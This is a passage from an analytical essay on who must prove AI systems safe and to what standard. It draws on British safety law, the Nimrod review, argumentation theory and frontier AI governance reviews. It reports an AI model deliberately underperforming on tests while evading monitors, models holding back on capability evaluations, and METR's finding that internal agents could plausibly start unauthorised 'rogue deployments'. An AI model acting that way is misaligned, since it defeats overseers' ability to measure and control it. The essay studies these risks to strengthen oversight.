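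Courts later disagreed about how heavy the burden was. CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* describes a Crown Court ruling that the accused need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue. That would have replaced the burden of persuasion with a lighter burden of production. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the accused would be convicted under the burden of persuasion but acquitted under the burden of production. According to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, the Court of Appeal appears to have settled the conflict in *Davies* in December 2002. LRB Consulting's *Section 40 is not your friend* warns employers that section 40 survived the challenge.

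Section 40 is close to what Prakken and Sartor call an inverted burden. If a company cannot prove that it did enough, the court treats it as having done too little.

Most employers face the question of who must prove safety only when they are prosecuted. Some laws instead require a written safety case that satisfies the regulator, as HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* explains. If HSE finds the case inadequate, it can reject the case or stop the work, so the operator has to persuade the regulator before anyone has been harmed.

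### "Safe anyway"

Putting the burden of proof on the right party achieves little if everyone involved already believes the conclusion. Regulations of 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, including the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who produced the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case had become paperwork to support that assumption. In Carneades, likewise, a statement that the audience assumes needs no argument.

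The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work, a Ministry of Defence team completed it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary of what went wrong. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many there were. The ministry's team later classified one of them, the fire hazard from a hot air duct close to the fuel system, as "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

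In September 2006 fuel ignited on the duct and all 14 people on board died. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* lists errors in the safety case that a sceptical reader could have found. The safety case claimed that a fire detection and suppression system protected the area, but there was none. It also stated that the duct was used only during engine start, but crews routinely used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet was having about 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

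Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. The fleet's history included those leaks, and a related duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004. Engineers had also modified the aircraft several times, so the early years provided little evidence about some of the later dangers. METR relied on a much shorter record for Opus 4.6, though it did not treat that record as conclusive.

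Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to focus attention on managing risks instead of assuming safety. In his 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he warned that GSN diagrams can become self-fulfilling because their top goal is to prove the system safe, though he still called safety cases "invaluable". A new name alone would not have helped the Nimrod, but a rule against flying any aircraft with an open catastrophic hazard might have, if someone had checked that it was followed.

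### What AI developers have to show

The AI Act sets binding duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the European Union. They can choose to show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model.

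OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of rules. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. For each model, OpenAI documents why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This documentation resembles a safety case that lists some of its defeaters in advance. If OpenAI has reason to believe the justification has been seriously undermined, it updates its report to the EU.

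| Rules | What the company has to show | To whom | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| British duty in an ordinary workplace | Doing more was not reasonably practicable | A court, if prosecuted | Balance of probabilities |
| British safety case laws | Risks are as low as reasonably practicable | The regulator | Enough to satisfy the regulator |
| EU code of practice | The model's systemic risks are acceptable | The EU's AI Office | OpenAI describes no standard of proof |
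| California's SB 53 | It has published a framework and follows it | The public and state authorities | OpenAI describes no standard of proof |

The California law mainly requires a developer to avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and to follow its own framework. The developer does not need the state's permission to release a model. The EU code goes further by requiring the developer to argue that the risk is acceptable. But the developer also proposes the criteria for what is acceptable, so a regulator who disagrees has a weaker basis for objecting than a British inspector, who can cite *Edwards*.

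OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" rather than a standard of proof, but it does commit to some cautious rules. It treats the result of any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under that rule, the reviewer of M would only need to show that M might cross the threshold, and the developer's 30% score would probably not be enough to rule that out.

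Vague terms still leave OpenAI considerable freedom. Its second tier for loss of control requires, among other things, that a model can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, when testers push it to, the model can deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing, and that it can sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. Whether this counts as "reliably" depends on how often the model has to succeed and under what conditions. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory.

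The rules also have gaps. The lawyer Stijn Huijts argued in September 2026 that the EU's AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release, so an incident in a test environment may fall outside it. OpenAI applies its framework to internal use in only some cases, for risks that a model gets around oversight.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. According to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving a release, or ask for more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, so the group is more like an expert witness than a judge.

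The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is above the leaders. Zico Kolter chairs it, and the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who has evaluated AI models for the US government, has joined it. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee and the full board reviewed the safety assessment of an earlier model, o1, and have the authority to delay a release. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited has oversight instead.

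OpenAI's release of Astra shows how little outsiders learn about such decisions. OpenAI paused internal work on the model in August 2026, then released it on 3 September as its first to reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability. The safety overview lists new protections and gives evidence that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. It does not state who approved the release, how they weighed the favourable evidence against the unfavourable, or how sure they had to be.

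*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", just as food and drug manufacturers may not be the sole judges of their own products. It calls for independent bodies to help set the thresholds as well as check whether models meet them. A reviewer who could only check whether models met a threshold would have had no say when Anthropic changed the wording of its own.

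### A standard from the costs of error

Courts take their standards from statutes and precedents. A new field could instead derive one from the loss each kind of mistake causes. Let *p* be the probability that a system is safe, *K* the loss from accepting an unsafe system, and *B* the loss from rejecting a safe one, which is mostly lost benefits. Correct decisions cause no loss.

1. Accepting the system has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)K, because it does harm only if it is unsafe.
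2. Rejecting it has an expected cost of *p*B, because the benefits are lost only if it is safe.
3. Accepting is better when (1 − *p*)K < *p*B, which rearranges to *p* > K/(K + B).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the system needs a probability of safety above 50%, which resembles the preponderance of the evidence standard. The threshold rises to 90% if K is 9 times B, and to 99% if K is 99 times B.

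The standard also determines which disputes affect the decision. In the small Bayesian network for M, confidence that M was below the threshold fell from 96% to 81% and then 62% as holding back became more likely. Suppose that being below the threshold means being safe. The developer should then release M in all three cases if K equals B, and in none of them if K is 99 times B. The argument about holding back affects the decision only at some ratios in between. If K is 9 times B, the developer should release M only in the first case.

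Releasing and rejecting M are rarely the only options. Suppose wrongly releasing M would cost $990 million, wrongly rejecting it would cost $10 million, and *p* is 95%. Release has an expected cost of $49.5 million and rejection one of $9.5 million, so rejection is better. But a test that settled the question with certainty would be worth up to $9.5 million. The developer could also reduce K, for example by releasing M only to vetted customers. If that cut the possible harm to a tenth, the probability required for release would fall from 99% to about 91%.

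### Whether anyone knows the numbers

The calculation requires a probability, and Gordon and Walton doubted that people in a dispute usually have one. The costs are about as hard to estimate. Only their ratio matters, which helps a little, but for a new kind of catastrophe people could reasonably disagree about the ratio by a factor of a hundred.

In its own cost-benefit analyses, the HSE varies the uncertain assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. If K might be anywhere between 10 and 1,000 times B, the standard lies between about 91% and 99.9%. A model at 85% fails throughout that range, so assessors don't need to settle the ratio. Whether a model at 97% passes depends on the ratio. An assessor who thinks 10 and 1,000 equally likely should use the average, 505, which gives 99.8%. This is close to the stricter standard because the higher ratio contributes nearly all the expected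 harm.

The HSE also does not allow a cost-benefit analysis to be the only argument that a risk is low enough. This rule seems wise for AI, since a developer could choose K and B to suit its conclusion as easily as it could choose argument weights.

The standard depends as much on whose losses are counted as on their size. Suppose K is 99 times B for society as a whole, but the developer would bear only 1% of K because most of the victims would be other people. If it bears all of B, its own calculation gives a standard just under 50%. Even an honest and rational developer would then release a model that everyone else would want it to hold back. Its standard can instead be too high if most of the benefits would go to others, such as patients. The standard should therefore not come from the developer's own balance of losses.

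### Whether severity should raise the standard

In the formula, a worse possible harm raises K and the standard, unless the benefits rise with it. British practice goes further. Lord Justice Tucker said in *Edwards* that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have, and the HSE infers that the acceptable disproportion should grow with the risk. If K is 9 times B, the standard is 90%. Multiplying the harm by ten, the highest factor in the HSE's rules of thumb, raises the standard to about 99%.

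An economist might object that this counts severity twice, since K already includes it. The HSE replies that risk estimates are imprecise and that errors matter more when the stakes are higher. It adds that society dislikes one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. The first reply is stronger for AI, where the estimates are poor and the worst outcomes have no precedent. Irreversible harm is a further reason, because the benefits of later models cannot make up for a catastrophe that prevents people from enjoying them.

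But a standard can be too high for any evidence to meet. If K is a million times B, the developer needs to be 99.9999% sure, yet assessors can barely distinguish 98% from 99.3%. Such a standard amounts to a ban, and it would be more honest to call it one. When the possible harm is extreme, it is usually better to limit it through restricted access or stronger containment, because a developer can show that these safeguards work more easily than it can show that the chance of harm is only one in a million.

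### Should the developer have to prove safety?

The main argument for putting the burden on developers is that they have the evidence. In the lecture slides *Safety Cases*, Kelly (2011) includes this imbalance of knowledge among the reasons for requiring safety cases. A regulator who had to prove M dangerous would depend on the developer's records, and the developer would have little reason to look for problems or pay for expensive tests.

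The British record gives this some support. More than 650 people a year died at work when the 1974 Act became law, and the figure has since fallen below 200. Elliott and Appleby credit the Act with part of the fall but say other social and economic trends may have contributed. However, the figures cannot show how much of the fall is due to section 40, and most workplace hazards are far better understood than AI models.

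The main argument against such a duty is that it encourages the one-sided evidence Nancy Leveson complained of. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it so. Sujan and colleagues (2016) also cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases help regulators. Wilkinson, replying to Leveson, counters that it is difficult to show that safety cases prevented accidents that never happened. That is true, but it leaves both sides without good evidence.

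Section 40 also raises a question of fairness, because a company that took every reasonable precaution can be convicted if it cannot prove that it did. This objection is weaker when the decision is whether to release a model, because making a developer wait is not a punishment. But people who would have benefited from the model also lose out, even though they had no part in the dispute.

The developer's proof is also hard to check because the developer knows more than the reviewer. The official adviser on the Nimrod's safety case approved it without reading it, but even a reviewer who reads all of an AI safety case may see only what the company chooses to share. The law could leave the burden of persuasion on the developer while giving outside teams the access and money to look for evidence against the developer's case. In the dispute over M, the most useful objection came from a team of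 this kind.

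## How the cases compare, and what to do when the audience is itself disputed

In each of the nine cases, somebody has to decide how much weight an argument gets and how much proof is enough. The table compares who decides this and how.

| Case | What carries the weight | Who sets it | Standard | What an objection does | Whose assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carneades | A number for each argument | The audience | A proof standard for each statement | Competes on weight, or removes its target if it is an exception that holds | The audience's |
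| Value-based argumentation | The value an argument promotes | The audience ranks the values, and whoever draws the graph assigns them | Surviving the attacks that succeed | Fails if its target's value ranks higher | The audience's |
| Weighted attacks and graded strength | A number for each attack or argument | Voters, experts or the user | A budget or a cut-off, which the user chooses | Lowers strength gradually, or drops out within the budget | The user's |
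| Assurance 2.0 | Judgements about which doubts are minor | The developer | No remaining doubt that could change the verdict | Blocks the claim until the developer resolves or accepts it | The developer's, open to challenge |
| Confidence methods | Probabilities or degrees of belief | The assessor | Usually none | Lowers confidence, sometimes barely | The assessor's, especially about independence |
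| Cyber safety case | Estimated probabilities | Experts or language models | No "unacceptable" risk | Joins a queue ranked by likelihood, impact and effort | Those of whoever writes the briefing |
| Sabotage risk | Verbal ratings of each safeguard | Anthropic, then METR | "Very low" | METR rates its severity | Anthropic's, partly checked |
| Automated research risk | A staff survey, or METR's own evidence | Anthropic, then METR | "Very low" | Defeated the argument but not the conclusion | Each party's own |
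| British law and AI rules | Evidence about risks and precautions | A court or regulator, or the AI developer | Fixed by law in Britain, mostly left to AI developers | Can defeat whoever bears the burden if it goes unanswered | The law's, or the developer's |

The formal systems calculate precisely what follows from the weights, but someone else has to supply them. The disputes over Anthropic's models had no numerical standard. Only British law has a standard that someone outside the dispute has already set.

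A different audience can therefore reach a different verdict from the same arguments. This causes little trouble if the parties agree on the audience, but the developer of model M may want its own safety board to decide while the reviewer wants a regulator. They could appoint someone to decide, accept only the conclusions that every reasonable audience accepts, combine the audiences, report which weights would change the verdict, or agree on the terms before they see the evidence.

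### Appointing somebody to decide

In the trials that Gordon and Walton model, the court appoints a judge or jury as the audience, but the law sets the standard of proof and the burden of persuasion. At OpenAI, the leaders who decide on a release both weigh the evidence and judge how much is enough. To copy the courts, OpenAI would have to give these two jobs to different people.

An appointment assumes that both parties accept the decision-maker and that the decision-maker understands the case. To check that understanding, Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker write a "personal understanding statement", claiming to understand the case well enough for this particular decision and listing what they do not grasp and whether it matters. A member of M's safety board, for example, might admit to having no idea how often capable models hold back. Others can then test whether the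 decision-maker understands the case well enough, for instance by asking them to predict how a change would affect the argument. The researchers designed such tests, but nobody has taken them yet.

Whoever appoints the audience can exploit that power, because the choice of audience largely determines the weights. Formal independence helps only if the independent body uses its powers. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

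Courts limit the danger by allowing appeals. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a similar arrangement for other groups, in which one person can settle a deadlock but members can appeal if they think that person has used the power badly. Long experience with courts shows that appointing someone to decide ends disputes, but it is weaker evidence that the decisions are correct, particularly for a technology with no precedents.

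### Accepting only what every reasonable audience accepts

A more cautious answer extends objective acceptance from rankings of values to weights and assumptions. For M, this leaves very little that the developer and the reviewer both accept. Both accept the test scores, but under the standard of clear and convincing evidence, the developer accepts S, the claim that M is below the threshold, while the reviewer accepts neither S nor its negation.

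Parties who reach the same conclusion may not share enough arguments to support it. With the invented weights for the sabotage dispute, Anthropic and METR both met the standard of clear and convincing evidence, but with different sets of arguments. The one argument they shared, from limited abilities and monitoring, had a weight of 0.5 against 0.3, which is enough only for a preponderance.

The answer also depends on who counts as reasonable. If everybody does, one person who gives B1 (the outside team's result) a weight of 1 can block S permanently. It seems fair to exclude people who deny that M scored 30%, or who trust a kind of test only when they like the result. But excluding somebody for giving B1 a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.4 would be taking the developer's side. Requiring people to be honest and consistent still leaves a wide range of weights.

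If the developer has to prove S, an opponent of M only needs to get one hostile audience recognised as reasonable. If the reviewer instead has to prove that M is dangerous, the developer only needs the same recognition for one friendly audience.

There is some experimental evidence on whether people want such a rule. Martin Caminada and Gabriella Pigozzi proposed methods for groups under which no argument is accepted or rejected against any member's judgement. The supposed advantage of these methods is that every member can defend the result in public. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016), Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues tested the idea on 400 Americans recruited online.

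Each participant read six stories about a committee of ten that had split either 6–4 or 9–1. They chose whether it should adopt the majority's conclusion or declare itself undecided and leave the matter to further investigation or another body. Participants favoured the majority in 64% of answers. Telling them that every member would have to defend the decision, or would share the blame if it was wrong, made no significant difference.

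Support for the majority was lower when the decision would harm somebody, such as a footballer facing a three-game ban (59%, against 68% otherwise). It was also lower after a 6–4 split than after a 9–1 split. The paper reports 58% for 6–4 and 64% for 9–1, but groups of similar size with those results could not average 64% overall, so the 9–1 figure was probably about 70%.

So people seem to dislike indecision, even when the alternative overrides a minority. But the harm in these stories fell on the person the committee was judging, whereas wrongly accepting M could harm people who had no part in the decision. The experiment also measured what people thought was appropriate, which may differ from what leads to correct decisions.

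### Combining the audiences

If unanimity is too strict a requirement, the obvious alternative is a vote. Suppose three reviewers agree that M's test shows it is below the threshold only if M performed as well as it could and the tasks represent the real danger.

| | Did M do its best? | Do the tasks represent the danger? | Does the test show that M is below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
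| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. M passes if the reviewers vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from the results, but it fails if they vote on the conclusion directly. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit call the general version the discursive dilemma.

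A long safety case can make the problem worse. If ten reviewers each reject a different one of ten necessary premises, nobody accepts the conclusion even though each premise has 90% support.

Replacing majority voting with a cleverer procedure does not remove the problem. List and Pettit consider groups of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, the combined claim that both are true, and its negation. They want the group's judgements to be complete (it accepts each statement or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). They prove that no procedure can guarantee this while meeting three conditions:

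- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of rational individual judgements.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a statement depends only on the members' judgements on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

Any workable procedure therefore has to give something up, such as anonymity if it appoints a decision-maker, or completeness if it requires a large majority. With *k* statements, contradictions become impossible if each statement needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the group. For the three statements about M, that is more than two-thirds, so all three reviewers would have to agree.

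Voting only on the premises gives up systematicity. This suits a safety board, which can then publish reasons that support its decision. But voting this way gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the premises. In the example, the developer would lose a two-to-one vote on whether the test is sound. If it split that question into the two premises, it would win both votes.

Discussion can also help, even if it does not produce agreement. Majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of reviewers can be lined up so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side, because the majority then shares the views of the reviewer in the middle. If reviewer 3 came to doubt the tasks as well, the three would line up from most to least trusting. The majority would hold that M did its best, that the tasks do not represent the danger, and that the test fails. However, discussion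 is not guaranteed to have this effect.

Rankings of values cause a similar problem. Suppose one reviewer ranks measured results first, caution second and judgement third. Another ranks caution first, then judgement, then measured results, and a third ranks judgement first, then measured results, then caution. Majorities then prefer measured results to caution, caution to judgement, and judgement to measured results, so the group's preferences form a cycle. Two of the three reviewers accept S, but the group has no ranking that could justify accepting it.

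The group could instead vote on which attacks succeed. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* proves that any rule that always produces a graph some ranking could justify must violate anonymity, independence (deciding each attack separately) or monotonicity (extra support never hurts). *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) proves related results for people who accept, reject or remain undecided about each argument. It also identifies restrictions on the graph's shape under which voting on each argument gives a rational result, so a small dispute may avoid the problem.

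List and Pettit's theorem covers only yes-or-no judgements, so the parties might try averaging their weights. For M, the averages are 0.7 for A1 (the test score), 0.4 for A2 (the survey), 0.45 for B1, and 0.45 for D1 (M's suspicion of being tested). The exception fails because 0.45 is below the minimum of 0.5, and S meets the standard of clear and convincing evidence.

But averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the reviewer claimed a weight of 0.8 for D1 instead of an honest 0.6, the average would rise to 0.55. The exception would then hold, A1 would drop out, and S would fail to meet even the preponderance standard. With a larger panel, the median would be safer, because a member whose weight is already above the median cannot raise it by claiming a higher one. The parties would still have to agree on who sits on the panel.

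### Reporting where the verdict flips

The parties can also leave the choice of audience open and publish what an audience would have to believe. If the exception fails, A1 counts, and an audience must then give A1 a weight above 0.5 and more than 0.2 above the weight of B1 for the standard of clear and convincing evidence to be met through A1.

| Weight of B1 | Weight that A1 must exceed |
|---|---|
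| 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 or more | No weight is enough |

If D1 has a weight above 0.5, A1 does not count and the survey would have to meet the same standard. Readers can insert their own weights. A reader who gives B1 a weight of 0.5 and A1 a weight of 0.6 can see that a modest improvement in the test would change the verdict. If they instead give B1 a weight of 0.8, no improvement in the test would help unless it also weakened B1.

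This works only if the parties agree on the graph and the standard, and mean the same thing by 0.7. Barrett and colleagues (2026) chose not to publish numbers for the strength of evidence in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, because the necessary estimates were highly subjective and the evidence overlapped. They used five verbal categories instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The parties can still state a flip point in words, such as "S fails if the test is only weak evidence".

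METR's reviews come close to this. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to make clear which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. In its review of the automated research argument, METR said that without outside evidence it would probably have requested much more information and might have rated some of its objections as critical. Readers learn more from that explanation than from the shared verdict of "very low".

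A developer can exploit the method by changing only one weight at a time. If A1 starts at 0.6 and B1 at 0.5, reversing the verdict takes a change of more than 0.1 in either weight alone, but just over 0.05 in each if both change. A report should therefore include the smallest combined change that reverses the verdict, which a search like the one for the inverse problem could find.

Publishing a flip point also gives the developer a target. Gordon and Walton observe that a party can judge whether it needs stronger arguments only if the audience reveals its evaluations, which a jury does not do during a trial. A developer that knows it needs 0.7 may run a better test, but it may instead press the reviewer to move from 0.6. The HSE's practice of varying uncertain assumptions gives the method some support, but it does not show that boards decide better when they see flip points. If reasonable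 weights lie on both sides of 0.7, somebody still has to decide what to do with M.

### Agreeing on terms before the evidence arrives

In Gordon and Walton's model, a dispute has an opening stage, in which the parties establish what is at issue and who has the burden of persuasion, before they present their arguments. M's developer and reviewer could use such a stage to agree in writing on:

- what the threshold means, including how many attempts M gets and which tools it may use
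- which claims both sides concede
- the standards for S and for each exception
- how test results will determine the weights
- what happens to M if S remains unproven

As with weighing functions, fair terms are easier to agree on before anyone knows whom they will favour. Anthropic's staff survey shows what can happen when a question is open to different readings. According to METR, Anthropic explained that the employees who changed their answers had been "forecasting an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, but working through the definition with employees first would have left less room for reinterpretation.

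The terms also have to cover both possible results. For one set of research tasks, Anthropic specified what a score below 0.6 would rule out, but not what would follow from a higher score, and Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher. A complete agreement would have covered how strongly a score above 0.6 counted against the model.

The nearest real example is the checklist that METR sent Anthropic near the start of the 2025 review. Besides the question about training on the model's reasoning, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that no training had aimed to silently reduce the model's relevant abilities, and that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during training. But the checklist only established the facts, and did not commit either party to a conclusion if Anthropic could not confirm an assumption.

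Agreement in advance assumes that neither side has seen the results, but a developer may have been testing its model for months. It could offer terms that sound strict but that it already knows M satisfies. To prevent this, the parties could agree on terms before training ends, or an outside team could choose new tasks afterwards.

The parties also cannot foresee every argument when they agree terms. An agreement written before anyone had thought about models recognising tests would not have included D1. The parties should be able to add such an argument later, provided they publish the verdict with and without it. Medical researchers register their trial plans in advance for much the same reasons, but no experiment seems to have compared safety reviews with and without agreed terms.

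### Assumptions chosen to win

An audience's assumptions can matter more than its weights. Suppose the reviewer keeps all the original weights, including 0.6 for D1, but assumes that M did its best. Under the Carneades definitions, the exception then fails, whatever weight D1 has. A1 counts again, which raises the highest standard S meets from scintilla to preponderance. A developer could gain more by slipping that assumption into a list of agreed facts than by strengthening any of its arguments.

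The opening stage makes this possible because a claim that nobody questions counts as conceded. A developer could open with 200 claims and hope the reviewer overlooks one that matters. The reviewer could respond by questioning all 200, forcing the developer to waste time on trivial ones.

The best reply is to test assumptions the same way as weights. An assessor removes each assumption in turn, recalculates the verdict, and requires an argument for any assumption whose removal changes it. The assessor should also remove related assumptions together, because the verdict may survive losing either of two assumptions but not both. Most assumptions will probably make no difference, so the parties can concentrate on the few that do.

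This check shows which assumptions matter, but not whether they are true. After the 2025 review, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith. Someone other than the developer should verify any assumption that could change the verdict, by examining the training records or interviewing staff.

### Evidence that only one side can see

Some evidence has to stay secret because publishing it would help attackers or competitors. In 2025 METR stated which redacted details affected its own assessment, so readers who could not see the evidence still knew where in the argument it mattered.

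A later exercise shows that secrecy can still hide a lot. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. Unlike in some earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the public report.

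Companies could leave without any announcement until they approved the use of their confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If companies tend to leave when the findings are bad, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is. METR also admits that it needs good relationships with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant.

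The review of DeepMind's safety case recommends controlled disclosure, in which the developer says that secret evidence exists, explains its role in the argument, and shows it to trusted reviewers. In a graph, the evidence can appear as a labelled box with a weight set by a reviewer who has seen it. Anybody can then calculate the verdict with and without that box. If M passes only with the box, outsiders at least know they are relying on the reviewer. The reviewer should be free to publish that fact, and the developer should not be able to withdraw quietly once the review has begun.

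### Who drew the graph

All these answers start from a graph, and the graph's author decides what can be disputed. According to DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its situation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one. A reviewer who stayed within this graph would mostly discuss the tests of those two abilities.

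The six reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* instead looked for their own routes to harm. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They then looked for ways to cause such harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes.

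The CrowdStrike case is a good objection to DeepMind's assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion minimum. Both were accidents, so they do not show that a model could deliberately cause such harm and escape notice. Still, they show that the step from "no stealth" to "no severe harm" needs an argument, and reviewers who only checked the test scores would probably have missed this.

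The team also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. In one, they challenge the use of the tests. In another, they challenge the reliance on human oversight, since a model can produce work faster than people can check it. In the third, they argue that tests of a finished product are insufficient without evidence about how the company developed it and how its staff work.

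Reviewers can misuse this freedom as well. The team set out to show that the system was unsafe, which counters the developer's bias but introduces the opposite one. A reviewer could also define severe harm so that the model was bound to fail. Feakins and colleagues ask who should decide which hazards count, and argue that regulators, users and developers all need a say in how much remaining risk to tolerate.

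For M, the developer and the reviewer could each draw a graph before seeing the other's, then compare them. They would have to explain why any box appears in only one graph. If they could not agree on whether to include it, they could calculate the verdict both ways, as with a disputed weight. This takes time. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single round, with very little back and forth with the company. The reviewers think closer contact would have let them reject the safety case early and ask for the missing information before doing the rest of the work.
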